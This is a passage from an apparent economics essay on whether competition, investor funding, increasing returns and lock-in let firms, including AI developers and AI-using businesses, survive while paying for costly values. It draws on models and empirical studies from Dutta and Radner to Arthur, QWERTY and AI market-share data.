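Crowding also helps strategies that are losing ground. Near the equilibrium, each group's returns rise as its share falls. A drop of ten percentage points in the trend followers' share would raise their return by nearly two points a year, enough to cover a substantial overhead. However, the researchers chose the settings so that each strategy would be profitable somewhere. Crowding also doesn't protect a costly value from a rival that uses the same strategy without the cost. If some trend followers have a 0.1% overhead and others have none, both gain equally when trend following becomes rare, and those without the overhead still grow faster.

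### Why a profit-maximising firm eventually fails

The models so far concern whether a firm or investor keeps its share. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) study whether a firm goes bankrupt, and reach almost the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In their model, a profit-maximising firm is certain to fail, while some others may last for ever.

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm starts with some capital and has random earnings, which it can keep or pay out to investors. It fails if its capital reaches zero. They define profit maximisation as maximising the expected value today of all future payouts. They don't count earnings that stay in the firm, because a firm could maximise those by never paying its investors anything.

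Each dollar the firm keeps makes bankruptcy less likely and may earn a return. But the benefit shrinks as capital grows, and at some level, *b*\*, another dollar is worth less kept in the firm than paid to the owners. The firm therefore pays out everything above *b*\*. Because its capital never exceeds that level, there is always some chance that a run of losses will bankrupt it before it recovers. The firm faces this risk again and again, so it eventually fails.

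A firm that regularly pays out less than it earns on average can keep building its reserve. If it has average yearly earnings *m*, a variance of earnings *v*, starting capital *y* and a constant yearly payout *w* below *m*, then

probability of surviving for ever = 1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*v*)

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and starts with $50 million of capital. Setting it up cost another $20 million that no one can recover, and the interest rate is 5%. The profit-maximising level *b*\* is then about $84 million.

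| Payout policy | Chance of surviving for ever | Value today of payouts, per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above $84 million (maximum profit) | 0% | $2.34 |
| $8 million a year | 39% | $1.51 |
| $5 million a year | 71% | $1.15 |
| $2 million a year | 86% | $0.51 |

The profit-maximising firm in this example is certain to fail, but it lasts 116 years on average. If ten such firms start every year, about 1,160 will exist at any time in the long run. If one firm that will never fail also starts every year, it will take 1,160 years for the never-failing firms to match that number. Dutta and Radner's result is therefore about the very long run, as is the claim that any cost is fatal.

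### Why investors fund firms that don't maximise profit

Friedman's argument could still hold if investors funded only profit maximisers, but in Dutta and Radner's model they care only about expected returns. They can't put all their money into the most productive firms, so they also fund less productive ones. The least productive firm they fund sets the minimum return that every other firm must offer. If that return is $1.10 per dollar invested, investors will also accept $1.15 from the firm that pays out $5 million a year. The entrepreneur can use the difference between what the firm could offer and what investors demand.

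Dutta and Radner's entrepreneurs use this freedom to save, whereas values usually cost money, which leaves a firm with less to build a reserve, just as a higher payout would. But a small overhead does little damage here. If the firm that pays out $5 million also spends $100,000 a year on a principle, or 1% of its average earnings, its chance of surviving for ever falls from 71.3% to 70.6%, and investors lose less than a cent per dollar. However, a firm that adds a few million dollars a year to its reserves could last for ever and still end up with an insignificant share of a market that doubles every decade.

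The result depends on several assumptions:

- Returns to capital decrease. With constant or increasing returns, the model's maximum profit is either zero or infinite, and there is no level at which a firm should start paying out its earnings.
- Raising new money after heavy losses is costly. If it were cheap, a profit-maximising firm could refinance after every crisis. Dutta and Radner argue that it would still fail eventually if each rescue cost enough more than the last.
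- Competition for capital leaves some firms with room to spare. This happens when firms differ in productivity and few are at the very top. It also happens when starting a firm involves no unrecoverable costs, because each firm then earns its highest return on its first few dollars and can offer less on the rest.
- No one can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. If copying takes any time at all, some firms can still get funding without maximising profit.

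Takeovers could weaken the result, since a buyer might dismiss an entrepreneur who holds too much cash. Dutta and Radner also leave out competition for customers. Their preliminary work suggested that under such competition, profit maximisers are guaranteed neither to outlast other firms nor to fail.

### When a small cost is fatal, and whether AI firms meet the conditions

In these models, a small cost can eliminate a firm in two ways. A rival that is equally accurate and thrifty can slowly outgrow the firm, but only if the firm pays the cost out of money it would otherwise have invested and the cost stays the same for hundreds or thousands of years. Lack of funding can eliminate it faster. If investors can see the shortfall and can immediately create as many otherwise identical firms as they like, they have no reason to fund the costly one, so it disappears before competition for market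 share begins, however small the cost.

The companies that develop leading AI models don't fit either description well. They fund growth with investors' money as well as their own earnings, as Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public illustrates, so 1% less surplus need not mean 1% less growth. Investors also can't copy a leading developer at will, because only a few companies have enough computing power and major improvements can take about a year to spread between them. A developer with unusually good prospects can therefore afford some costly values and still offer investors the market return. A weaker developer that can barely raise money may be unable to afford even a 1% overhead if investors can detect it.

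It is less clear whether Dutta and Radner's warning about profit maximisers applies to these developers. A developer can run out of money, but returns may not decrease over the relevant range if more computing power and more users make each additional dollar more productive.

Businesses that use AI are easier to copy, because a newcomer can rent the same model on the day it opens. If most of a company's advantage comes from the model, its competitors will have similar costs, and it will have little room to act on values that raise its own costs. A company with loyal customers, skilled staff or private data has more room, because competitors can't rent those.

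AI agents that pay for their own copies would come closest to meeting the conditions under which a cost is fatal. They could reinvest everything they earned, and an operator could start a lean copy as quickly as a costly one. As long as there was more work to do, a second copy might earn as much as the first, so returns would be roughly constant and an agent would have no reason to stop at a level like *b*\*. An operator who could see that one version's values cost 0.1%, and who didn't care about those values, would start the other version. If no one could see the difference, selection would have to work through differences in growth, which takes thousands of rounds at a cost that small.

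## What industries show about costly firms

Government surveys record the inputs and output of individual factories, so economists can check how thoroughly competition removes the inefficient ones. They find that inefficient producers operate for years alongside efficient ones in the same industries.

### How far firms in one industry differ

The usual measure of efficiency is *total factor productivity*, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) reports that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. If the gaps above and below the median are proportionally equal, the plant at the 10th percentile makes 28% less than the median plant.

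A modest value overhead would be hard to notice among differences this large. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an overhead of 5% of output moves a median plant down only to about the 42nd percentile, and one of 20% moves it to about the 19th.

The gaps are wider in poorer countries. Hsieh's *Productivity issues and economic growth* puts the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity, measured by revenue, at 5.6 in China and 5.7 in India. These ratios partly reflect obstacles to competition. In the model in Hsieh and Klenow's *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2008), a plant with unusually high revenue per unit of input would normally expand until its price fell and the advantage disappeared. If it doesn't expand, something is holding it back, such as a lack of credit or a subsidy to its rivals. Hsieh and Klenow calculate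 that reducing these gaps to the American level would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India.

Firms that depend on such protection can quickly shrink relative to their competitors. In Hsieh's figures, state-owned plants produced 40.7% of the value added in China's industrial survey in 1998 and 20.4% in 2003. The ratio of their value added to that of all other plants fell by about 18% a year. But the government also sold or closed many state firms in those years, so competition accounts for only part of the decline.

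Individual plants' productivity gaps fade faster than the overall spread might suggest. Syverson reports that a plant typically keeps 60% to 80% of its gap from one year to the next, so the gap halves in 1.4 to 3.1 years. At that rate, a plant that starts 28% below the median would be 2.5% to 10% below it after five years. A value overhead need not fade, because it lasts as long as the firm keeps the value. Some productivity gaps also last longer than these averages imply, since Klenow (2022) lists among the main facts about the subject that much of the dispersion persists.

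Part of the measured dispersion is error, as Rotemberg and White (2017) point out. A plant that misreports its capital looks more or less efficient than it is. Errors that changed at random every year would make each plant's measured productivity fluctuate, but 60% of a gap survives each year, so such errors can make up at most 40% of the variance. Even at that maximum, the true American ratio would still be about 1.66, and the true gaps would hardly fade. Errors that recur every year, such as overlooking one plant's better-trained workers, could account for more.

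### What predicts growth and exit

According to Syverson, more productive firms are more likely to stay in business than less productive ones, and this result is consistent across studies from many countries, periods and industries.

Most surveys record revenue but not the number of units sold, so a plant can look productive either because it makes more or because it charges more. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated the two in 2008, using American plants with data on physical quantities. They found that efficient plants tend to charge less. If one bakery gets 10% more bread than another from the same inputs but sells it 9% cheaper, the two look equally productive by revenue. Physical efficiency and strong demand each helped plants survive, and earlier studies had understated both effects by combining them. Competition removes firms that can't make enough money, so a bakery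 that follows a costly principle may still survive if it is on a busy street.

Growth is a more direct test, because selection should make efficient firms grow faster. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, studied 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees between 2000 and 2007. They divided each industry's productivity growth into improvements within firms and shifts of employment towards more productive firms. They then measured how much of the variation in firms' sales growth could be explained by productivity. The table gives the result for the median industry in each country.

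| Country | Firms | Productivity growth due to shifts between firms | Variance in yearly sales growth explained by productivity | Variance explained using averages over several years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% | about 10% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% | about 15% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% | about 10% |
| United States (listed firms) | 3,049 | 9% | 15% | about 15% |

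Changes in productivity, rather than its level, accounted for almost all of the explained variance in yearly growth. In the median industry, a firm that became 1% more productive had about 0.2 percentage points more sales growth that year. If it stayed at the new level, its growth then returned to normal. Taken literally, these results imply that a firm that adopts a 10% overhead would see its sales drop by about 2% once and then grow as fast as before, whereas a cost in the sense of *s* recurs every round.

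That reading is probably too favourable to costly firms, because a factor that explains little of the variance in growth can still put a firm at a lasting disadvantage. Suppose firms' yearly growth typically varies by 30%, and the level of productivity explains just 1% of the variance. A firm one standard deviation below the average, which is about 40% less productive in these samples, would then grow 3 percentage points a year more slowly. At the same rate, a value that lowers productivity by 1% would slow growth by 0.06 percentage points a year, and selection would need about 7,700 years to reduce the market share of firms with that value from 50% to 1%.

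Dosi and colleagues suggest that selection looks weak partly because an industry contains several separate markets. A Fiat 500 does not compete with a Ferrari, so comparing their makers' productivity is little help in predicting which will gain customers. A firm may face much stronger selection from a rival that sells nearly the same product. They also could not distinguish firms that closed from firms with missing data, so they measured selection through growth alone.

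Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992) found a larger role for selection in American manufacturing. Shares of output shifted from unproductive plants to productive ones, which contributed a lot to productivity growth, although entry and exit mattered little over five-year periods. The two studies partly measure different things. A plant that automates may sell more with fewer workers, so its share of output rises while its share of employment falls. Dosi and colleagues used employment shares for their first calculation.

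Profit predicts growth even less well than productivity does. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) followed a representative sample of independent American firms founded in 2004 through their first eight years. Firms that became more productive tended to grow faster, and more productive firms were more likely to survive, though productivity explained only a modest part of the variation in exit. Profitability had a negligible effect on growth and no significant effect on survival. *Corporate performances and market selection*, an earlier study of French and Italian manufacturers by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, also found that productivity and profit were only weakly linked to growth.

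These results are a problem for models in which firms grow by reinvesting their profits. Value overhead usually comes out of profit, and if a firm with lower profits grows about as fast as its rivals, the overhead has little effect on its market share. However, some young firms may report low profits because they are spending heavily on expansion, which would partly hide how much low profits from other causes slow growth.

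### Employers who discriminate

None of these studies measures values. The closest real test of whether competition eliminates a costly preference concerns employers who discriminate by race or sex. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker argued that an employer with a "taste for discrimination" gives up income to indulge it, for example by paying white workers more than equally productive black workers would accept. Kenneth Arrow concluded from this in 1973 that if some firms did not discriminate at all, only they would survive in the long run.

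Suppose a firm has revenue of $100, wages of $30, other expenses of $60 and a profit of $10. If it pays 10% more for labour because it refuses to hire certain people, its profit falls to $7. If profit alone determined growth, so that the firm grew by 7% a year instead of 10%, its size relative to an otherwise identical competitor would fall by 2.7% a year. Its market share would take about 170 years to fall from half to 1%.

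Competition might reduce the cost of prejudice to employers. According to *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America*, Becker argued that less prejudiced firms enter the market and hire black workers at lower wages, which increases demand for these workers and narrows the wage gap. Prejudiced employers then pay little extra for white workers. Competition could therefore remove most of the effect of prejudice on wages while leaving many prejudiced employers in business. Becker did not claim that competition would make anyone less prejudiced.

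Levine, Levkov and Rubinstein tested the part of the argument about entry. American states removed restrictions on banks at different times, making it easier to start new businesses outside banking. In states with relatively high racial prejudice, deregulation reduced the racial wage gap left unexplained by education and experience by about a quarter after five years. Segregation between workplaces also fell. If the gap kept shrinking at the same percentage rate, it would halve in about 12 years, but the effect could stop once the first wave of new firms had entered.

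Two other studies examined whether discriminating firms close sooner.

Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, used Austrian records that link employers to their workers over many years. They treated a low share of women, compared with the industry average, as a sign of discrimination. Start-ups with the lowest shares closed about 18 months earlier than those with a median share. Those with the highest shares lasted about as long as the median. Many highly discriminatory firms that survived hired more women over time, so competition changed some firms' behavior as well as eliminating others.

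Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, used a more direct measure of discrimination. In 2004 Pager and colleagues sent teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, to apply in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City. The men were matched for appearance and social skills and carried equivalent fictitious résumés. White applicants received a callback or an offer 31% of the time, Latino applicants 25% and black applicants 15%.

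Pager then looked up 139 of these employers in a business database in 2010, after the financial crisis. Of the 33 that had shown evidence of discrimination against the black applicant, 12 (36%) had closed, compared with 18 (17%) of the other 106. The odds of closing were 2.8 times as high for the first group, and controlling for size, assets or industry did not reduce the ratio. But with so few closures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.2 to 6.7.

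A single visit is also an unreliable test of whether an employer usually discriminates. Some managers who usually treat applicants equally may have called back only the white applicant that week, and some prejudiced ones may have called back no one. If these misclassifications were random, they would make the difference in closures look smaller than it was.

### Bad managers and costly preferences

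Even a large difference in closures does not show that discrimination caused them. Pager notes that employers often describe hiring by "gut feeling", and that managers who choose staff by intuition may choose investments the same way. Discrimination would then be a sign of bad management that makes firms fail for other reasons. Similarly, low shares of women in Weber and Zulehner's data could reflect founders with few contacts, or a line of business that attracts few women and is riskier than the rest of its industry.

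If prejudiced managers also tend to be bad at running a business, the failure of their firms can make prejudice rarer even if prejudice itself costs nothing. But closure rates would then overstate how much discrimination costs a well-run firm. They would also be a poor guide to a value such as honesty if honest managers are no worse than others at running a business.

A study of American manufacturing plants by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske (2002), which Pager summarises, illustrates that lower profits need not lead to elimination. Plants that employed more women were more profitable, especially where the plants had market power. Yet over five years, these plants did not gain on the others through growth or changes of ownership, though five years may have been too short a period.

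### How large a cost markets remove, and how quickly

About 7.3% of the discriminating employers in Pager's sample closed each year, compared with 3.1% of the others. This disadvantage reduced the ratio of discriminators to other employers by about 4.3% a year. At that rate, discriminators would take about 100 years to fall from half of all firms to 1%. The sample period included a severe recession, when selection may have been unusually strong.

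The Austrian result gives a similar figure under the rough assumption that firms close at a constant rate. About half of new firms close within five years, according to research that Dosi and colleagues cite, which implies an average life of 7.2 years. Shortening that average by 18 months raises the closure rate by 3.6 percentage points a year. Taking the 18 months off the five-year median instead raises it by 5.9 points. The fall from half to 1% would then take between about 80 and 130 years.

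The evidence from discrimination therefore fits costs of roughly 4% to 6% a year, which markets would take about a century to eliminate if nothing else changed. It can't show what happens to much smaller costs. To detect a cost of 1% a year through closures over six years, a study like Pager's would need about 1,000 employers that discriminate and 1,000 that don't. For a cost of 0.1%, it would need about 90,000 of each. Weber and Zulehner found that only firms far below the median closed sooner, which is consistent with small departures from the median costing firms little, or with their effects being too small to detect.

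The productivity data also show that plants tens of per cent less efficient than their competitors remain in business for years, and the growth studies suggest that a large shortfall in efficiency may cause only a small yearly loss of share.

### How AI markets differ

In the deregulation study, the pressure on discriminating employers came from new firms. Because new firms can rent a model far more easily than train a leading one, selection through entry should be stronger among businesses that use models than among those that develop them. Dosi and colleagues found that selection among new firms was stronger in services, low-technology industries and less concentrated industries. Many businesses that buy from leading AI developers are in such industries, while the developers themselves are in a concentrated, high-technology industry.

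Customers may find it easier to compare AI developers than the firms in these studies. A programmer can send the same task to two models and switch to the better one the same day, whereas someone who wants a small car won't buy a sports car just because its maker is efficient. Averages for whole industries may therefore understate how strongly customers select among similar models.

Faster copying also makes a constant overhead matter more. If AI firms copied each other's methods, but not each other's values, until the typical spread in efficiency was 5%, a 5% overhead would move a median firm to about the 15th percentile. In American manufacturing, the same overhead would move it to the 42nd.

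Selection through profit is already weak among ordinary new firms, and investors who accept losses weaken it further. But these investors usually want growth in return, so they are likely to be less patient with a value that slows growth than with losses. If funding became scarce, developers would have to pay for their principles out of revenue, and an overhead that had not affected their growth could begin to slow it.

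## Increasing returns and early leads

A firm may also survive with higher costs than its rivals because it got ahead early. A product has *increasing returns* if it becomes better or cheaper as more people use it. Engineers learn from every hour a new aircraft flies, so later buyers get a more reliable plane than the first buyers did. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more connecting railways use it. If customers gain enough from choosing what others have chosen, they may prefer the leading product even if its maker's values make it slightly worse.

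### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how large a lead has to be to lock in a technology. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the best.

Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order and keep whichever they choose. Half of the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each customer values their preferred technology 5 units more than the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value for the next customer.

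At first everyone takes their favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, like winnings in a coin-tossing game. If A happens to get 50 customers ahead, its larger following is worth 5 units, which exactly cancels a B-lover's preference. Once the lead is any larger, B-lovers choose A too. From then on every newcomer adds to A's lead, and B never gets another customer. Arthur calls this *lock-in*. The same arithmetic gives the largest disadvantage that a lead can make up for:

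largest disadvantage = gain per adopter × lead

If the product would otherwise be worth 100 units to a customer, a lead of 50 customers can offset an overhead of up to 5%. This limit keeps rising after lock-in, because each new customer adds another 0.1 units of value.

Before lock-in, an overhead lowers a technology's chance of winning. Suppose A's values make it worth 1 unit less to everyone. A-lovers now prefer it by only 4 units, while B-lovers prefer B by 6. B locks in when it gets 41 ahead, but A has to get 61 ahead. The chance that A wins is

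(A's current lead + 41) / (41 + 61)

which is 40% if the two start level. A head start of ten customers raises it to 50%, and a head start of thirty raises it to 70%. If the overhead is only 0.1 units, A wins 49% of the time without any head start.

A value hurts a technology's chances more if it changes which technology people naturally prefer. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* covers the case in which the two kinds of customer are not equally common. If the payoffs are as in the original example but 51% of newcomers prefer B, A's chance of winning from a level start falls from 50% to about 12%. Such a small majority has this large an effect because it accumulates over thousands of arrivals.

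A lean rival is a simpler case because its advantage is the same for every customer. If the overhead is 1 unit, a leader with that overhead gets all the newcomers when it is more than ten customers ahead and none when it is fewer than ten ahead.

Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), shows that two technologies share the market when each gets worse as it becomes more popular, because customers turn to whichever one is behind. Hydroelectric power is an example, since builders use up the best dam sites first. Arthur also notes that two technologies can coexist if the gains from learning eventually run out.

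### Leads when firms compete every round

Arthur's customers choose once, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers again and again. To express a lead as a cost per round, suppose that a firm twice as large as its lean rival grows 1% faster each round because it can buy more chips and learn from more users, and that each further doubling of the ratio adds another 1%. The firm then holds its position if

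cost per round = 1% × log₂(its size / the rival's size)

| Size relative to the lean rival | Largest cost the lead can carry |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.14% |
| 1.5 times | 0.58% |
| 2 times | 1% |
| 4 times | 2% |
| 10 times | 3.3% |

The balance is unstable. A firm twice its rival's size with a cost of 0.9% pulls further ahead every round. With a cost of 1.1%, its lead shrinks, which reduces the advantage of its size and makes the lead shrink faster. Without increasing returns, any constant cost eventually drives the odds towards zero. Increasing returns prevent this if the larger firm's cost is below the limit, unless bad luck or a new technology first removes its lead.

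The 1% is an assumption. If doubling the ratio adds only 0.1% to growth, every cost in the table falls to a tenth, and a firm would need to be twice its rival's size to offset a cost of 0.1%.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY typewriter keyboard is the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged its keys by trial and error to stop the typebars from jamming. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) reports that the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and that rival designs had already removed the mechanical reason for the layout. The middle row of one competing keyboard held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

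Touch typing was then developed, and its inventors adapted it to QWERTY from the start. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a new typewriter was becoming cheap, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY. David concludes that the industry standardised on the wrong system. As evidence he cites US Navy experiments in the 1940s, in which the faster Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

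The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reject the example. In *The Fable of the Keys*, they examined typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. Three of the ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. The argument continues, and Galbraith and Kay (2025) side with the critics in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, calling QWERTY's inferiority a misconception.

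Their other test case is the competition between Betamax and VHS, two formats for home video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, whose early lead did not make up for a drawback that buyers could see and cared about.

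Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three kinds of outcome that depend on history: those that do no harm, those that people regret but could not have foreseen, and those that people knew were inferior and could have avoided at a net gain. They doubt that the last kind is common. But a small value overhead can survive without an outcome of that kind. If learning a new keyboard layout takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, the typist has to type for about 2,000 hours to get the time back, and many would sensibly not bother. Both sides can therefore accept that a product a few per cent worse than its rival may keep its users, but they disagree about products that are much worse.

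Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that investors can overcome an early lead. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is better for the first adopters but B improves faster. If someone owns B and expects a hundred adopters, they can afford to spend more than A's owner to attract the early ones.

A rival without the leader's overhead does not improve any faster than the leader, so its owner has a harder task. If each adopter always adds 0.1 units, the rival never catches up and no subsidy pays for itself. Suppose instead that the gains stop at 500 adopters. The leader has passed that number, while the rival has 400 adopters and a 1-unit advantage from having no overhead. The next customer would be 9 units worse off with the rival, and the gap would shrink by 0.1 units with each customer who joined. The owner would have to pay about 410 units in subsidies before customers joined without one.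 If the owner could then charge for the full advantage, it would recover the money after a total of about 500 newcomers. With an advantage of 0.1 units it would take about 5,000 newcomers, and with 5 units about 100. Investors are therefore much more likely to fund a challenge to a leader with a large overhead than to one with a small overhead, especially in a market that may change before they are repaid.

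In *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, Klein (2010) quotes a review of Doug Puffert's history of railway gauges. According to the review, railway builders lacked perfect foresight, but they understood that a lead is self-reinforcing and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred.

### What could keep an AI developer ahead

Some AI developers may be trying to do the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge software developers per token, with no subscription fee. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* interprets this as a sign that they are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit.

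The data that users generate may be one source of increasing returns. *The Memory Wars* (2025) describes a loop in which an assistant that remembers its users serves them better, so they use it more and it learns more about them. The paper predicts that this will produce a winner-take-all market. But much of what an assistant remembers about one person is useless to anyone else. Such memory makes existing customers reluctant to leave without improving the product for new ones.

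The difference matters in a growing market. Suppose a costly developer has 60% of customers, none of them ever leaves, and it attracts 40% of newcomers because its product is slightly worse. If the market doubles every year, its share falls to 50% after one year, 45% after two and 42.5% after three. To keep 60%, it would need an advantage that newcomers also notice, such as a model that has improved through wide use, or coding tools that programmers have already built around the model.

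A leader can also use its revenue to buy more computing power and train a better model, which can give it an advantage over newcomers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, note that the data, computing power and expertise needed to train a leading closed model limit competition among its makers. But popularity can also slow a service down when too many customers send requests at once, and a developer that needs more chips than anyone else may have to pay a higher price for them.

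### How readily customers switch

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% had different main assistants for different tasks. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%. For coding, however, Claude was the first choice in 33% of cases, close to ChatGPT's 39%, so ChatGPT's large lead in everyday use gave it little advantage where users cared about a particular skill.

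*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller survey, found even more use of multiple platforms. Among its 170 active users, the average person used 2.8 platforms and only 17.6% used just one. About 31% of the Claude users had switched to it from another platform, compared with 9% of the ChatGPT users, though the Claude figure is rough because the sample included only 45 Claude users.

Stored memory could make people less willing to switch assistants. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that the largest firms will gain market share as users build up years of personal history with one assistant, and that rights to transfer this history would weaken the effect. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) treats the difficulty of exporting data as a temporary engineering problem.

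Whether a small overhead matters could depend on how easily users can export their history to another assistant. Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month and its values make it 1% less useful, a loss of 20 cents a month. If a user values an hour at $10 and needs an hour to teach a new assistant their preferences, switching to one without that loss takes more than four years to pay off. If an export tool cuts the work to five minutes, switching pays off in about four months.

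Large businesses have more reason to look for small savings. A company that spends $100,000 a month on a model could save $1,000 a month by avoiding a 1% overhead. If testing a replacement costs $20,000, the company recovers that money in 20 months, or in two months if the overhead is 10%. Services such as OpenRouter make switching technically easy by offering hundreds of models through one interface.

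Yet many businesses concentrate on one model. Demirer and colleagues examined companies that used Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these companies sent over 90% of their requests to a single model. Nearly all of the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so the figures are weak evidence about loyalty to a developer.

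OpenRouter's data are better for comparing developers, and they show rapid turnover. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60% of tokens, and none of them existed in February. If usage strongly reinforced itself on this marketplace, the lead would have been harder to overturn.

But customers who changed models often stayed with the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other developers' models fell little. A developer can keep its customers when it replaces a model, which favours a value that it puts into every version.

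Customers' loyalty to Claude is hard to explain by price or test scores. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Customers on OpenRouter still used Claude more. Tools built around Claude may have locked customers in, or customers may have valued something the benchmark missed. Of these two explanations, only lock-in would let a model keep an overhead that its customers dislike.

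### How customers respond to price

If a developer passes the cost of a value on to customers, the effect on sales depends on how they respond to prices. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model and estimated that a 1% higher price reduces a company's usage by about 1.1%. At that rate, a host whose overhead added 10% to its price would lose only about 10% of its usage, even if other hosts offered the same model for less.

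The estimate describes day-to-day changes, some of which came from OpenRouter's software choosing a host automatically. Customers may respond less to the price of a model itself, because leaving it means switching to a different model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, also found a weak response to price overall. Companies with critical tasks paid high prices, while hobbyists moved to cheap models.

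Customers may respond much more to price over a longer period. In 2025 open models cost about 90% less than closed models that performed equally well on benchmarks, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December. Their share had reached 45% in August as more capable open models appeared, then fell when customers took up new closed models from xAI. Nagle and Yue (2025) found a similar pattern, with closed models taking 80% of tokens at six times the price. By OpenRouter's own figures, however, open models handled 78% of its tokens in one week of November 2026. Better open models, rather than price, may explain much of that rise. But an overhead that seems harmless in a month of sales data could lose a developer many customers over a year. Closed models kept most of the spending, which suggests that customers with valuable tasks were slower to leave.

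### Whose values an early lead protects

Increasing returns protect whichever design is ahead, whatever its values. In the example with a 1-unit overhead, a costly design attracts every new customer if it leads a lean rival by more than ten customers. If the lean design leads by ten instead, the costly one is 2 units worse for the next customer, 1 because of its overhead and 1 because of its smaller customer base. A value that could survive in the leading product may therefore be eliminated in a product that arrives second.

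A value's costs therefore matter most before anyone has a lead. A two-day delay hardly changes a developer's chance of getting ahead, and if it does get ahead, lock-in could preserve its values for as long as the lead lasts. Values that delay a developer by many months would almost never benefit from lock-in, because the developer would rarely get ahead, and lock-in would protect a leader without those values just as well.

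A lead protects a developer's values only from competitors. The developer's managers can still drop a costly principle without losing customers, because the tools and habits that keep customers from leaving rarely depend on it. The lead also lets managers adopt a principle that would have ruined the company when it was small.

### Persistent path dependence

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers leads that might last as long as civilisation. He looks for events that could easily have gone differently, and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably raise or lower its expected value. He thinks several such events are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive.

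His main example is a government that uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, to enforce a constitution. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to uphold it, gives it control over the police and army, and stores copies in many places. As later versions learn and change, officials can reload the original to check that the newer ones still follow the same goals. People who live indefinitely, or who choose the preferences of the next generation, could preserve their values in a similar way.

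This kind of persistence does not depend on increasing returns. A world government has no rivals, so the cost of its values cannot reduce its share of power. If several powers remain, the cost still matters. If two countries start out equal and one has a constitution that slows its growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, that country would have about 27% of their combined resources after a thousand years. Its share would stop falling if both countries reached the limits of growth, and the loss would matter less if defence were so much easier than attack that the larger country could not use its advantage. MacAskill discusses both possibilities as reasons the future might become more stable.

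MacAskill disputes the usual objection that the effects of present actions will "wash out" because values and institutions have always changed. He replies that people in the past died, could not control what their successors believed, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes, but that new technology may remove those limits. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. He isn't confident that the events he describes will happen, but estimates that the range of possible values of the future will narrow by about a third this century.

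Even if he is right that something will become permanent, it is harder to predict whether a particular action now will improve the outcome. For example, a campaign to put concern for animals into an early AGI's constitution could succeed but preserve a crude version that later generations would have improved.

Competitors who expect the winner's values to last forever would also have a strong reason to give up anything that slows them down during the contest. If a country expects 1% more effort to decide who writes a permanent constitution, it may abandon a principle it would have kept through centuries of ordinary competition. Values that slow a competitor down are safer if the leader is far enough ahead to keep them, or if competitors can agree beforehand to preserve them whoever wins.

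## When customers, regulators and partners reward a costly value

An early lead can shelter a costly value, but a value that brings in enough money needs no shelter. It pays for itself when

extra income + avoided losses > cost of the value

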